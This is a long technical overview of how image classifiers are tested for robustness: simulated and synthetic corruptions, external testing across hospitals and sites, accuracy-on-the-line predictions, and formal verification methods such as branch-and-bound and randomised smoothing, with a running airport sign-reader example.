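Modified photographs keep the original viewpoint and objects. In a simulated scene, engineers can also move the camera, park a truck in front of a sign or lower the sun. The simulator provides the correct label and the distance of every pixel. *VisionSIM* (2026) describes a simulator that first renders a clean scene and then applies a separate model of the sensor. Engineers can therefore run one rendered sequence through several camera models, or change the camera's settings, without rendering it again.

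Some simulators start from photographs of a real place. *NeRF-To-Real Tester* (2024) uses neural radiance fields, networks that learn a scene from photographs and render it from new positions. It applies them to an image classifier on an inspection drone and to an underwater robot. Turbulence can push both vehicles into unexpected positions. The paper evaluates whether the images are realistic and whether they expose inconsistent outputs.

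Realistic appearance is a weak measure of a simulator's fidelity, because an image can look right to people and still differ in ways that affect a network. A better check is to photograph real scenes, reproduce them in the simulator and run the classifier on both. The comparison should cover individual signs as well as error rates, because the rates can match when the failures differ. Suppose the classifier misses 40 of 1,000 signs in the photographs and 40 in the simulated copies, but only 10 signs are missed in both. The simulator then reproduces only a quarter of the real failures, and developers who fixed the simulated failures would mostly be fixing problems that do not occur on real taxiways.

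*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* provides part of such a comparison. Its software applies the same perturbations to a model alone, to the vehicle's hardware in the laboratory and to a real vehicle. This can show whether a failure of the model alone also occurs when the complete vehicle is driving. But even on the real vehicle, the software adds rain or smoke to the camera's images, so the comparison cannot show whether synthetic rain affects the model as real rain does.

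### Tools for defence testers

Evaluators in defence often receive a finished model without access to its design or training data. The US Department of Defense's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office runs a programme called Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) to give these evaluators common software. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* describes two tools the company contributes. XAITK highlights the parts of an image that influenced a model's answer, and the Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) modifies test images to represent particular sensors and conditions.

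General image-editing libraries can rotate an image or add noise, but NRTK's *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision* argues that they ignore the physics of the sensor. NRTK includes changes based on pyBSM, a physical model of imaging systems. *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data* (RichardWebster and Veenhuis, 2026) gives a worked example in which users apply the changes to sample images and run the analysis through MAITE, a common interface for JATIC tools, though it still calls field data "the gold standard".

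There is little public evidence from actual use. Kitware's *NAML 2026* (2026) announced a talk on testing ship-detection models with operational data, but the session was restricted. NRTK's *Validation and Trust* (2026) reports that this work simulated water droplets on the lens and used non-public images. The same document lists a second study of object detectors for overhead images, which used both restricted data and RarePlanes, a public collection of images of aircraft seen from above.

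In February 2026, NRTK's developers rated the correctness of its algorithms as verified but its operational realism as "in progress", because they were still collecting real degraded images for comparison. They consider the toolkit unsuitable for regulatory certification or for precise predictions of performance in use, partly because applying changes one after another may not reproduce effects that occur together. When a camera takes a picture, the atmosphere blurs the light before the sensor adds noise. A photograph already contains that noise, so blurring it afterwards smooths away some of the noise that a real image would have.

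### Does robustness to synthetic changes carry over?

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) raised the main objection to these tests in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They evaluated 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions and compared their robustness to synthetic changes with their robustness to new, unmodified photographs.

More accurate classifiers tend to do better on every test set, so the researchers corrected for this by fitting a curve to the results of 78 standard models. The curve predicts a classifier's accuracy on the new photographs from its accuracy on the ordinary test set. A classifier's effective robustness is its accuracy on the new photographs minus this prediction. If the curve predicts 69% and the classifier reaches 70%, its effective robustness is one percentage point.

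Effective robustness to image corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a newer test set collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure. That accounts for about 6% of the variation between models. Some single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted effective robustness on ImageNetV2 better than the average across corruptions did, but training on them did not make models substantially more robust to the new photographs. Only training on larger and more varied data improved robustness to several kinds of natural change, and the gains were small. In the best case on ImageNetV2, it reduced the loss of accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

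This is strong evidence against treating a good mCE as a sign of general robustness. It is much weaker evidence against using a fog sweep to predict performance in real fog, because ImageNetV2 contains ordinary photographs that differ from the original ImageNet photographs in subtle ways nobody has fully described. Results on synthetic fog could predict performance in real fog very well without predicting performance on ImageNetV2 at all.

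Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, made the more relevant comparison. They tested models on street scenes with synthetic corruptions and on photographs of real bad weather, and found a strong correlation in mean performance. The models performed segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, so the result may not hold for classifiers. A correlation in mean performance can also arise because better models do better on everything, an effect that Taori and colleagues removed. Even with a perfect correlation, synthetic tests would only rank the models correctly, and every model's miss rate in real fog could still be twice its rate in synthetic fog.

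A large pretrained model can handle image corruptions better than another model but handle other changes worse. DINOv2 beats SigLIP 2 on ImageNet-C, but on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings, it scores 66.4% and SigLIP 2 scores 78.6%. Across the nine models in *DINOv3* with scores on both data sets, the two rankings have a correlation of about 0.45, which could easily arise by chance with so few models. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) similarly reports that pretraining raised a ResNet-18's score by 19 points on data sets with controlled shifts but by only 8 points on real collections such as wildlife photographs, satellite images and tissue slides.

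Developers of the sign reader can check their fog model without collecting thousands of real encounters if they test it at visibilities where misses are common. The sweep predicts a miss rate of 3.1% at a visibility of 50 metres, so 400 real encounters at that visibility should produce about 12 misses. A count near 12 would give the developers some reason to trust the curve around 50 metres, while 35 misses would mean the synthetic fog is too easy. At 200 metres, where the classifier may have to meet its limit of one miss in 2,000, 400 encounters would probably produce no misses whether or not the fog model was right.

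## Testing at new sites, with new cameras and on new populations

Every image in a fog sweep still comes from the airports and cameras of the original test set. If the sign reader relies on something specific to San Diego, testing it on foggy pictures of San Diego will not reveal this. Evaluators need images from places, cameras or patients that were not used in development. Medical researchers call testing on such images external testing, as opposed to internal testing, which uses held-out images from the same sources as the training data.

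### Choosing what to hold out

To prevent leakage, developers already hold out whole groups of images, such as all those from one airport. Evaluators can also hold out whole hospitals or time periods. A claim about performance next year requires test images taken after the last training image. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of distribution shifts that occur in practice, includes several such tests. Its satellite classifiers are trained on images from 2002 to 2013 and tested on images from 2016 to 2018. Its wildlife classifiers are tested on photographs from automatic cameras at locations absent from the training data.

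The number of held-out groups limits what evaluators can conclude. If a classifier passes at all m hospitals in a random sample, evaluators can claim with 95% confidence that it would fail at no more than 1 − 0.05^(1/m) of all hospitals, by the same reasoning as for a test without a miss. This upper bound is 45% after five hospitals and 26% after ten, and reaching 5% takes 59 hospitals. Testing on a hundred thousand images from one new hospital gives a precise error rate for that hospital but little evidence about others.

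An average score can hide poor performance at one site or in one kind of weather, such as fog, so the satellite test in *WILDS* scores each classifier on the region of the world where it does worst. But the worst score is partly due to chance. If ten hospitals each supply 50 diseased patients and the classifier detects 90% of cases everywhere, the lowest of the ten measured rates will still be about 83% on average. Evaluators should name the groups before the test, collect enough cases in each, and report a confidence interval for the worst group's score.

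### Rebuilding ImageNet

The smallest change of source is a new test set built the same way as the original. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built ImageNetV2 this way. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, uploaded in a similar period, and paid online workers to select those that showed the intended class. The set had ten images for each of 1,000 classes.

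All the classifiers did worse on the new test set. The one that scored best on the old set fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. These drops are too large to be chance, which moves a score on 10,000 images by about one percentage point at most. They also don't fit the explanation that researchers had overfitted to the old set by tuning models on it for years. If they had, the newest models should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than the older ones. Each extra point on the old set went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one, and the classifiers' ranking hardly changed.

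The researchers then looked at how they had chosen the images. For each photograph they had recorded a selection frequency, the share of workers who picked it for its class. They drew three test sets from the same pool, and removed wrongly labelled images from each by hand:

| Average selection frequency | Average change from the old accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| 0.85 | −3.2 points |
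| 0.93 | +2.1 points |

A single decision about which correctly labelled photographs to keep moved the average score by 14 points.

A year later, *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) corrected the main result. With only about ten votes per image, the measured selection frequency is a rough estimate. Some photographs got into the new set through lucky votes and were harder to recognise than their frequency suggested. After new votes and a correction for this bias, only 3.6 points (± 1.5) of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. The retest is therefore weak evidence that classifiers fail on new images from an unchanged source, and much better evidence that a test set's difficulty depends on who filters it. The title of *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) suggests that researchers are still working on ImageNet's labels too.

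Anyone who discards pictures of blurred or half-hidden signs as unusable is removing real encounters from the sign reader's test. Evaluators should write down the grounds for exclusion before they see any results, and report how many images they excluded.

### Chest X-rays and the hospital shortcut

Moving to a new hospital can also remove a clue that the classifier depended on. In the best-known case, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network in Indiana. Of the Mount Sinai images, 34.2% were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% from NIH and 1.0% from Indiana.

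The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a classifier gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random one without. Guessing gives 0.5. A classifier trained on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two sources and 0.815 on patients in Indiana.

Evaluators could have spotted the problem without the Indiana data by testing each hospital's patients separately. The same classifier had an AUC of 0.805 on Mount Sinai's patients alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone. The combined figure is higher than both because telling the hospitals apart also raises the score when their patients are pooled. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without considering the lungs, gives an AUC of 0.861. A second network, trained to recognise the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the images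 from both. It could use the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

To test whether the shortcut caused the gap, Zech and colleagues assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and the groups differed only in how those cases were divided between the hospitals.

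| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The higher a classifier's internal AUC, the lower its AUC in Indiana. A developer who chose the one of these five with the highest internal AUC would have picked the worst one for Indiana. Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so each AUC there is uncertain by about 0.09 either way, and their exact order may be due to chance. The drop from internal to external AUC is statistically significant in all four unbalanced groups and absent in the balanced one.

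An AUC also understates how much worse a classifier can perform in practice at a new site. Zech and colleagues set the decision threshold separately for each test so that the classifier trained on both hospitals caught at least 95% of cases. Its specificity was then 70.6% at the training hospitals and 23.0% in Indiana, where it would have flagged more than three-quarters of the healthy patients. A real device's threshold would be fixed before it was used in Indiana, so its sensitivity could change as well.

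External testing does not catch a shortcut that works everywhere. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to look for the tube. It would pass tests at many hospitals and then miss untreated patients in an emergency department. Testers have to anticipate this and collect cases of collapsed lung without tubes. The National Academies describe a similar failure in a system that told bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background.

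Later work suggests that data from a single institution can differ enough to affect a classifier's performance. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a COVID-19 classifier on chest X-rays from two sets of patients at the same institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the first set, which ran from February 2020 to February 2021, and 0.67 on the second, which ran from March 2020 to January 2022. The periods overlap by almost a year, so the passage of time cannot fully explain the difference. A cleaner test of the effect of time would put every image after a fixed date into the test set.

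### Predicting new accuracy from old accuracy

Collecting labelled images at every new site is expensive, so testers would like to predict the results there from the test they have already run. The near-straight line in the ImageNet retest suggests that they sometimes can. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, tested each on data from the old source and from a new one, and plotted the two accuracies against each other.

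The points fit a line best when both accuracies are on a probit scale, which converts an accuracy a into Φ⁻¹(a), the point on a standard bell curve with a share a of the area to its left. The relation is then

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = u × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + v

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why this might happen. Each image has a difficulty and each classifier has a skill, and the chance of a right answer depends on skill minus difficulty. If difficulty follows a bell curve in both test sets, the formula holds exactly. The slope u then depends on how widely difficulty varies in each set, and v is negative if the new images are harder on average. They present the model as an illustration, not as the true cause.

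Suppose the sign reader's developers have tested two early versions at old and new airports. The first scored 90% at the old airports and 80% at the new ones, and the second scored 97% and 91%, which gives u = 0.83 and v = −0.23. If a third version scores 99% at the old airports, the line predicts 95.7% at the new ones, so its error rate would rise from 1% to 4.3%. The developers get this estimate without another visit, although they needed labels from the new airports to draw the line. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that methods that predict accuracy from unlabelled images alone generally fail on natural shifts.

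Extending the line to safety-critical error rates is much riskier. By the same formula, a miss rate of 1 in 2,000 at the new airports would require about 1 in 80,000 at the old ones. The published lines come from classifiers with error rates hundreds of times higher than that, and nobody knows whether they stay straight at such low rates.

The line also fits some shifts much better than others. R² measures this fit as the share of the variation in new accuracy that the line accounts for.

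| Change from old data to new | R² |
|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10), test set collected again | 0.997 |
| ImageNet, test set collected again | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 with synthetic fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images from later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras at new locations, pretrained models | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras at new locations, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |
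| CIFAR-10 with uniform random noise | 0.44 |

Classifiers can lose substantial accuracy on new data even when R² is high. The linear fit for ImageNet has one of the highest R² values, yet the classifiers tested lost 11 to 14 percentage points.

The relation can even reverse, so that models with higher accuracy on old data are less accurate on new data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that this can happen when the training data contain wrong labels and the images have many irrelevant features. A flexible model can fit a wrong label only by using accidental details of the image. Those details do little harm at the old site, but they change at the new site and cause errors. The researchers also prove a lower bound on the error at the new site for linear classifiers. Hospital data often have both wrong labels and irrelevant features, since software may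 extract the labels from written reports and every scanner leaves its own traces in the image. A shortcut caused the same kind of reversal in the X-ray experiment with unequal pneumonia rates.

### Camelyon17 and models that tie

The clearest failure of accuracy on the line comes from Camelyon17, a collection of microscope slides of lymph nodes from five hospitals. The hospitals stain and scan their slides differently. The original challenge had slides from all five in both its training and test sets, so it could not measure performance at a new hospital. For *WILDS*, researchers took the 50 slides with tumour annotations, cut them into small patches and held out whole hospitals. The classifier decides whether the centre of a patch contains tumour tissue.

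Miller and colleagues trained many networks on this version. Those with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each type of model over ten training runs did not remove this variation. Some of the variation may come from the test set, because its 85,054 patches come from a few slides at one hospital and many look alike. When the researchers imitated this with near-copies of a few CIFAR-10 images, accuracies on new data also spread out, and did so far more with the near-copies in the test set than in the training set.

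In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call the general problem underspecification. Training is underspecified when the data and the held-out score do not determine which of many different models it will produce. Suppose two networks differ only in their random starting weights, and training leads one to rely on the shape of the cells and the other on the colour of the stain. They would score the same on the held-out set, because both clues work at the training hospitals, and would perform differently only at a hospital with a different stain.

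Certification should apply to one frozen set of weights, not to the training procedure. If developers retrain a model with the same code and data but a new random seed, the new model may have the same internal score as the approved one but fail at a hospital where the approved one worked. Evaluators would have to repeat the external tests.

Developers also need a better way to choose among tied models. If the Camelyon17 accuracies were spread evenly between 50% and 95%, picking one of the tied models at random would give an average accuracy of 72.5% at the new hospital. Developers could instead compare the models at one outside hospital and keep another for the final test, which is possible with the Camelyon17 data. This helps only if the two hospitals differ from the training hospitals in similar ways.

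### What reduces the loss

Training on more images from the same source does not change the relation between accuracy on the old test set and accuracy on the new one. Miller and colleagues trained models on random subsets of 1% to 80% of CIFAR-10. Models trained on more images did better on both test sets, but their results stayed on the same line relating the two accuracies.

Training on data from more varied sources can improve performance on new data. In the pneumonia study, training on NIH data alone gave an AUC of 0.725 in Indiana, training on Mount Sinai data alone gave 0.756, and training on both gave 0.815. The combined data did best even though they contained the hospital shortcut, but with 39 cases the confidence intervals overlap. Taori and colleagues found that more varied data gave a small gain on ImageNetV2.

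Miller and colleagues considerably reduced the spread on Camelyon17 by training on strongly altered copies of the images, but they did not eliminate it.

**Pretrained models.** In the three comparisons that Miller and colleagues plotted, models pretrained on ImageNet were more accurate on both old and new data. On the small photographs and the satellite images, they followed the same line as models without pretraining, so their advantage on new data was no greater than their higher accuracy on the old data predicted. On the wildlife images, they followed a different line. One conjecture is that ImageNet's variety of viewpoints helps with new camera positions, which would matter less for satellite images, since these are always taken from directly overhead. On Camelyon17, pretraining did not make accuracy at the new hospital any more predictable.

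**Training for the worst case.** Ordinary training minimises the average loss. Distributionally robust optimisation minimises the loss on the worst group in the training data, or on the worst distribution within a set distance of the training distribution. This suits safety work, but Yu and colleagues, drawing on earlier comparisons, write that neither this method nor related ones have significantly outperformed ordinary training. They add that guarding against the worst distribution makes a model too pessimistic. The group version also protects only groups that developers have identified and collected images of, so it does not cover a hospital that uses an unfamiliar stain.

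**Adapting at the new site.** In self-learning, the classifier trains further on its own predictions for unlabelled images from the new site. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) reports an improvement on Camelyon17 but none on the satellite images or on RxRx1, a set of cell images. This is probably because the satellite and RxRx1 test sets mix images from many sources, so there is no single change to adapt to. Adaptation also changes the frozen weights, so each site would run an untested model.

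In these studies, pretraining and training on data from varied sources have worked best, but evaluators cannot assume that either will improve performance at an untested site.

### Unknown training data in pretrained models

An external test works only if the test images are new to the model, but developers who start from a large pretrained model often do not know what it was trained on. Public benchmarks have been online for years, so the billions of web images used to train a model may include the test images. This leakage would inflate the model's score.

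Overlap is harder to judge when the web collection contains no test images but plenty of photographs taken in snow. Good results in snow are then a real strength of the model, but they do not show that it would cope with a condition absent from the collection. *LAION-C* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for models pretrained on web collections, says that how far these models generalise is still underexplored. Miller and colleagues note that their theory of the straight line assumes that a model learned nothing about the particular change from old data to new, and that pretraining can break this assumption.

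This uncertainty affects published comparisons more than private acceptance tests. A web collection is very unlikely to include a hospital's unpublished slides or taxiway video that an airline recorded after the model's weights were frozen, so evaluators can still test a pretrained classifier fairly if they collect their own images and keep them offline. They cannot treat a high score on a public benchmark as evidence of how the classifier will perform at new sites.

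### Google's retinopathy classifier in Thai clinics

All the tests described so far use stored images, but in a clinic someone has to take the picture first. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand that used Google's classifier for diabetic eye disease. The classifier could cut the usual wait for a result from up to ten weeks to ten minutes, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*.

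The developers had set the system to reject photographs below a quality threshold. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reported that it rejected more than a fifth of them. Poor lighting in the clinics was one cause, according to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*, and network faults delayed other patients' results. In the American trial of IDx-DR, by comparison, the device could grade the images of 96.1% of patients.

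Refusing a poor image is safer than guessing, but someone else must then examine the patient. Suppose a classifier detects 90% of diseased patients among those it grades and refuses a fifth of all patients, diseased or not. If none of the refused patients reaches a specialist, the programme detects 72% of diseased patients. An external test on stored photographs would still give a figure of 90%, particularly if someone had already removed the poor ones.

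*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a prospective study in Thailand's national screening programme, had better results. It screened 7,940 patients between December 2018 and March 2020 and analysed 7,651 of them. For sight-threatening disease, the classifier was 94.7% accurate. It detected 91.4% of cases, while the regional retina specialists who checked its work detected 84.8%. Both had a specificity of about 95%.

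Those specialists reviewed every image as a safety measure, so the study does not show what happens to patients without that review. The study referred 31.5% of patients, but that figure combines eye disease, ungradable images and poor eyesight, so we cannot tell from it how many people had to travel because of a bad photograph. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a commentary on the study, describes the study's lessons about feasibility and delivering care as more valuable than its accuracy figures.

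Evaluations in other screening programmes cover more patients and longer periods. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* (2026) describes a Scottish evaluation over 11 years of past screening. The classifier could have cut manual grading to about 44% of episodes while detecting 96.6% of observable disease. An English evaluation used 20,258 consecutive screening episodes, so evaluators could not pick only the clear photographs. It found that such software could replace the first human grader at acceptable cost.

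## Proving that a classifier's answer cannot change

A classifier that reads every sign in a test correctly may still misread an image that differs from one of the test images by a few grey levels. Testers cannot try every such image. In formal verification, engineers prove mathematically that the classifier gives the same answer for every image in a stated set.

### Local robustness

*DEM* (Katz, Levy and colleagues, 2024) calls a network locally robust at an image x₀ if every image within a distance ε of x₀ gets the same class as x₀, where distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. If ε is one grey level, this covers every image in which each pixel is at most one level brighter or darker than in x₀.

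Each of the 50,176 pixels in one of the Airbus pictures can then take three values, so the set contains 3⁵⁰¹⁷⁶ pictures, a number with almost 24,000 digits. Random samples from this set are also very unlikely to include the dangerous pictures. Suppose a class score is a weighted sum of the pixels, with all weights the same size, w. If every pixel moves one level in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 50,176w. If each pixel moves up or down at random, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by √50,176 × w, or 224w. A random sample would have to fall 224 standard deviations from the average to match the worst case. Networks are more complicated than weighted sums, but over small distances they often behave like weighted sums.

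An adversarial attack is a more efficient search. It calculates which direction of change in each pixel lowers the correct class's score most and changes the pixels that way. If the attack finds a picture that the network assigns to a different class, called a counterexample or adversarial input, the network is not robust at x₀. If the attack finds nothing, a better attack might still succeed, so only a proof can show that the network is robust there.

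### Interval bound propagation on a small network

The simplest proof method, interval bound propagation, replaces every number in the network with a range. Take a picture with two pixels, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.5, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A network with two hidden units computes scores for classes A and B:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- score A = h₁
- score B = h₂ + 0.5

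For this picture, h₁ is 1.1 and h₂ is 0.1, so A scores 1.1, B scores 0.6, and the network answers A. With ε = 0.1, the ranges pass through the network like this:

1. x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6.
2. x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.9 and 1.3, and x₁ − x₂ between −0.1 and 0.3.
3. h₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.3, and h₂ between 0 and 0.3, because the maximum removes negative values.
4. Score A lies between 0.9 and 1.3, and score B between 0.5 and 0.8.

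The lowest possible score for A is higher than the highest possible score for B, so the answer is A for every picture in the set. The calculation takes about as much compute as running the network twice.

With ε = 0.2, the same steps put A's score between 0.7 and 1.5 and B's between 0.5 and 1.0. The ranges overlap, so the method cannot prove that the answer stays A. However, A scores 0.7 only if x₁ = 0.4, and B scores 1.0 only if x₁ = 0.8, so no picture gives both scores. The overlap is a false alarm, because the method does not account for both scores depending on the same pixels. In a deep network this error grows from layer to layer.

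### Tighter bounds and branch-and-bound

Linear bounds keep track of the pixels. With ε = 0.2, x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.3 and 0.5. Over that range, h₂ never exceeds the straight line from 0 at the left end to 0.5 at the right end, which is 0.625 × (x₁ − x₂) + 0.1875. Substituting this line for h₂ gives

A − B ≥ 0.375x₁ + 1.625x₂ − 0.6875

The right-hand side is smallest at x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.3, where it equals −0.05. This is much better than the −0.3 from intervals, but it is still below zero.

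The remaining error comes from replacing the bend in h₂ with a straight line. Branch-and-bound removes it by splitting the problem in two at the bend:

- **If x₁ ≥ x₂,** h₂ equals x₁ − x₂ exactly, so A − B = 2x₂ − 0.5. This is at least 0.1.
- **If x₁ < x₂,** h₂ is zero, so A − B = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5. This is at least 0.2.

A scores higher than B in both cases, which proves that the classifier is robust at ε = 0.2. The true limit for this picture is ε = 0.25. At ε = 0.3, the set includes the picture x₁ = 0.6, x₂ = 0.2, for which A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.9.

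Alpha-beta-CROWN, the leading verifier, combines these techniques on graphics processors. Several lines are usually valid for a hidden unit, and the "alpha" part adjusts the choice of line to get the tightest bound. The "beta" part includes the condition from each split, such as x₁ ≥ x₂, in the bound calculation. The verifier splits only the cases it cannot yet decide.

Computing time can grow exponentially because each split may double the number of cases. Thirty hidden units with undecided bends can produce about a billion cases. Given unlimited time, branch-and-bound would settle every case for a network built from such units, but in practice users set a time limit and some images remain undecided.

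### Certified accuracy and the verification competition

Researchers summarise the results as certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves local robustness at a given ε. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that accuracy under attack cannot be lower than certified accuracy. The share of images on which the network is truly robust lies between the two.

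Recent figures come from VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes six networks trained specifically to make proofs easier. For each network, the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN had 1,000 seconds per image on 10,000 test images. The second column gives ε in grey levels out of 255. CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are collections of small photographs.

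| Images and network | ε | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 2 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 8 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, standard | 1 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, wide | 1 | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

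At ε = 2, the wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the standard network, but it may be more robust. If all the undecided images turned out to be robust, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the standard network 72.6%. The undecided images across all six networks used almost five weeks of computing time.

These accuracies are far too low to meet the sign reader's limit of one miss in 2,000, and the changes they cover are small. A bright pixel that collects 10,000 electrons has random noise of about 2.5 grey levels, more than the ε of 2 in the first two rows.

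The competition also shows how proofs scale with network size. The next table gives alpha-beta-CROWN's results on six of its sets of problems.

| Problem set | Weights and other parameters | Proofs | Counterexamples | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformers | about 70,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Camera motion indoors (MetaRoom) | 0.5–7.4 million | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| German traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
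| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| ImageNet (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Difficulty depends on more than network size. VGG-16 is by far the largest network here, but some of its 18 problems are easier because they allow only a single pixel to change. The tiny transformers are harder to verify than their size suggests because their internal operations are harder to bound. Several sets exclude easy images, so these counts are not certified accuracies.

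The traffic-sign result is the most discouraging for safety work, because no verifier proved robustness in any of the 45 cases. The cases used three images per network and allowed changes of 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 grey levels. The networks restrict their weights to +1 and −1 to save computing power, and one of them classifies 96.5% of German signs correctly.

Alpha-beta-CROWN came first among 13 tools in 2026. It also came first among seven in 2025, as reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

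### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses only the network's answers, so it works for networks of any size or design, whereas branch-and-bound has to analyse the inside of the network. Cohen and colleagues published randomised smoothing in 2019, and *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) uses it as a standard method for comparison.

The user adds random noise to every pixel value of an image, with a bell-curve distribution of standard deviation s, and runs the network on many noisy copies. The answer is the class that wins the most votes. If the most common class has probability pA and the runner-up has probability pB, the vote cannot change for any image within the certified radius

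R = (s/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

where Φ⁻¹ is the same probit conversion as in the comparison of old and new accuracies. Distance here is the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, so many tiny changes add up.

The formula holds because moving the original image by a distance d only moves the cloud of noisy copies by d, and the old and new clouds overlap. In the worst case, the probability of the leading class falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/s) and that of the runner-up rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/s). These probabilities are equal when d = R.

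With s = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the values of Φ⁻¹ are 2.326 and −2.326, and the certified radius R is about 1.16. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Raising every value by one level out of 255, which no person could see, changes the image by √150,528 ÷ 255 = 1.52. This is more than R, so the guarantee does not cover it.

Users have to estimate pA by sampling, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence. To claim 99.9% confidence that pA is at least 0.99, they need 688 noisy copies that all get the same class. If 100,000 copies all get the same class, the radius rises to about 1.9, which covers one grey level of brightening but not two. At ten camera frames per second, the smaller radius from 688 copies would require 6,880 network runs per second.

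The guarantee applies to the vote, not the original network, so the system in use has to run the vote. Noise with s = 0.5 has a standard deviation of about 128 grey levels, and the network must recognise objects through it. Less noise makes recognition easier but reduces the radius.

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 32.7% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 1.5, with s = 0.5. On NIH chest X-rays, its method reaches 61.9% at a radius of 0.5 and, with more noise, 41.4% at a radius of 1.0. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports that methods that first clean up the noisy image with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, do better on ImageNet. They are also 9 to 12 times slower than the alternative the paper proposes.

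In a third approach, which needs neither sampling nor case splitting, developers build the network so that the gap between its two highest scores can change by at most L per unit of distance. If the gap for an image is m, the answer cannot change within a radius of m ÷ L, and calculating this radius takes only one run of the network. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) cites a conference paper on LipNeXt, which applies this approach to models with a billion parameters.

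### Brightness, blur, rotation and camera motion

Most of the images covered by these proofs differ from the original by tiny, unrelated pixel changes, which weather and cameras rarely produce. Engineers can instead describe a physical change with one or two parameters and prove that the classifier's answer stays the same over a range of parameter values.

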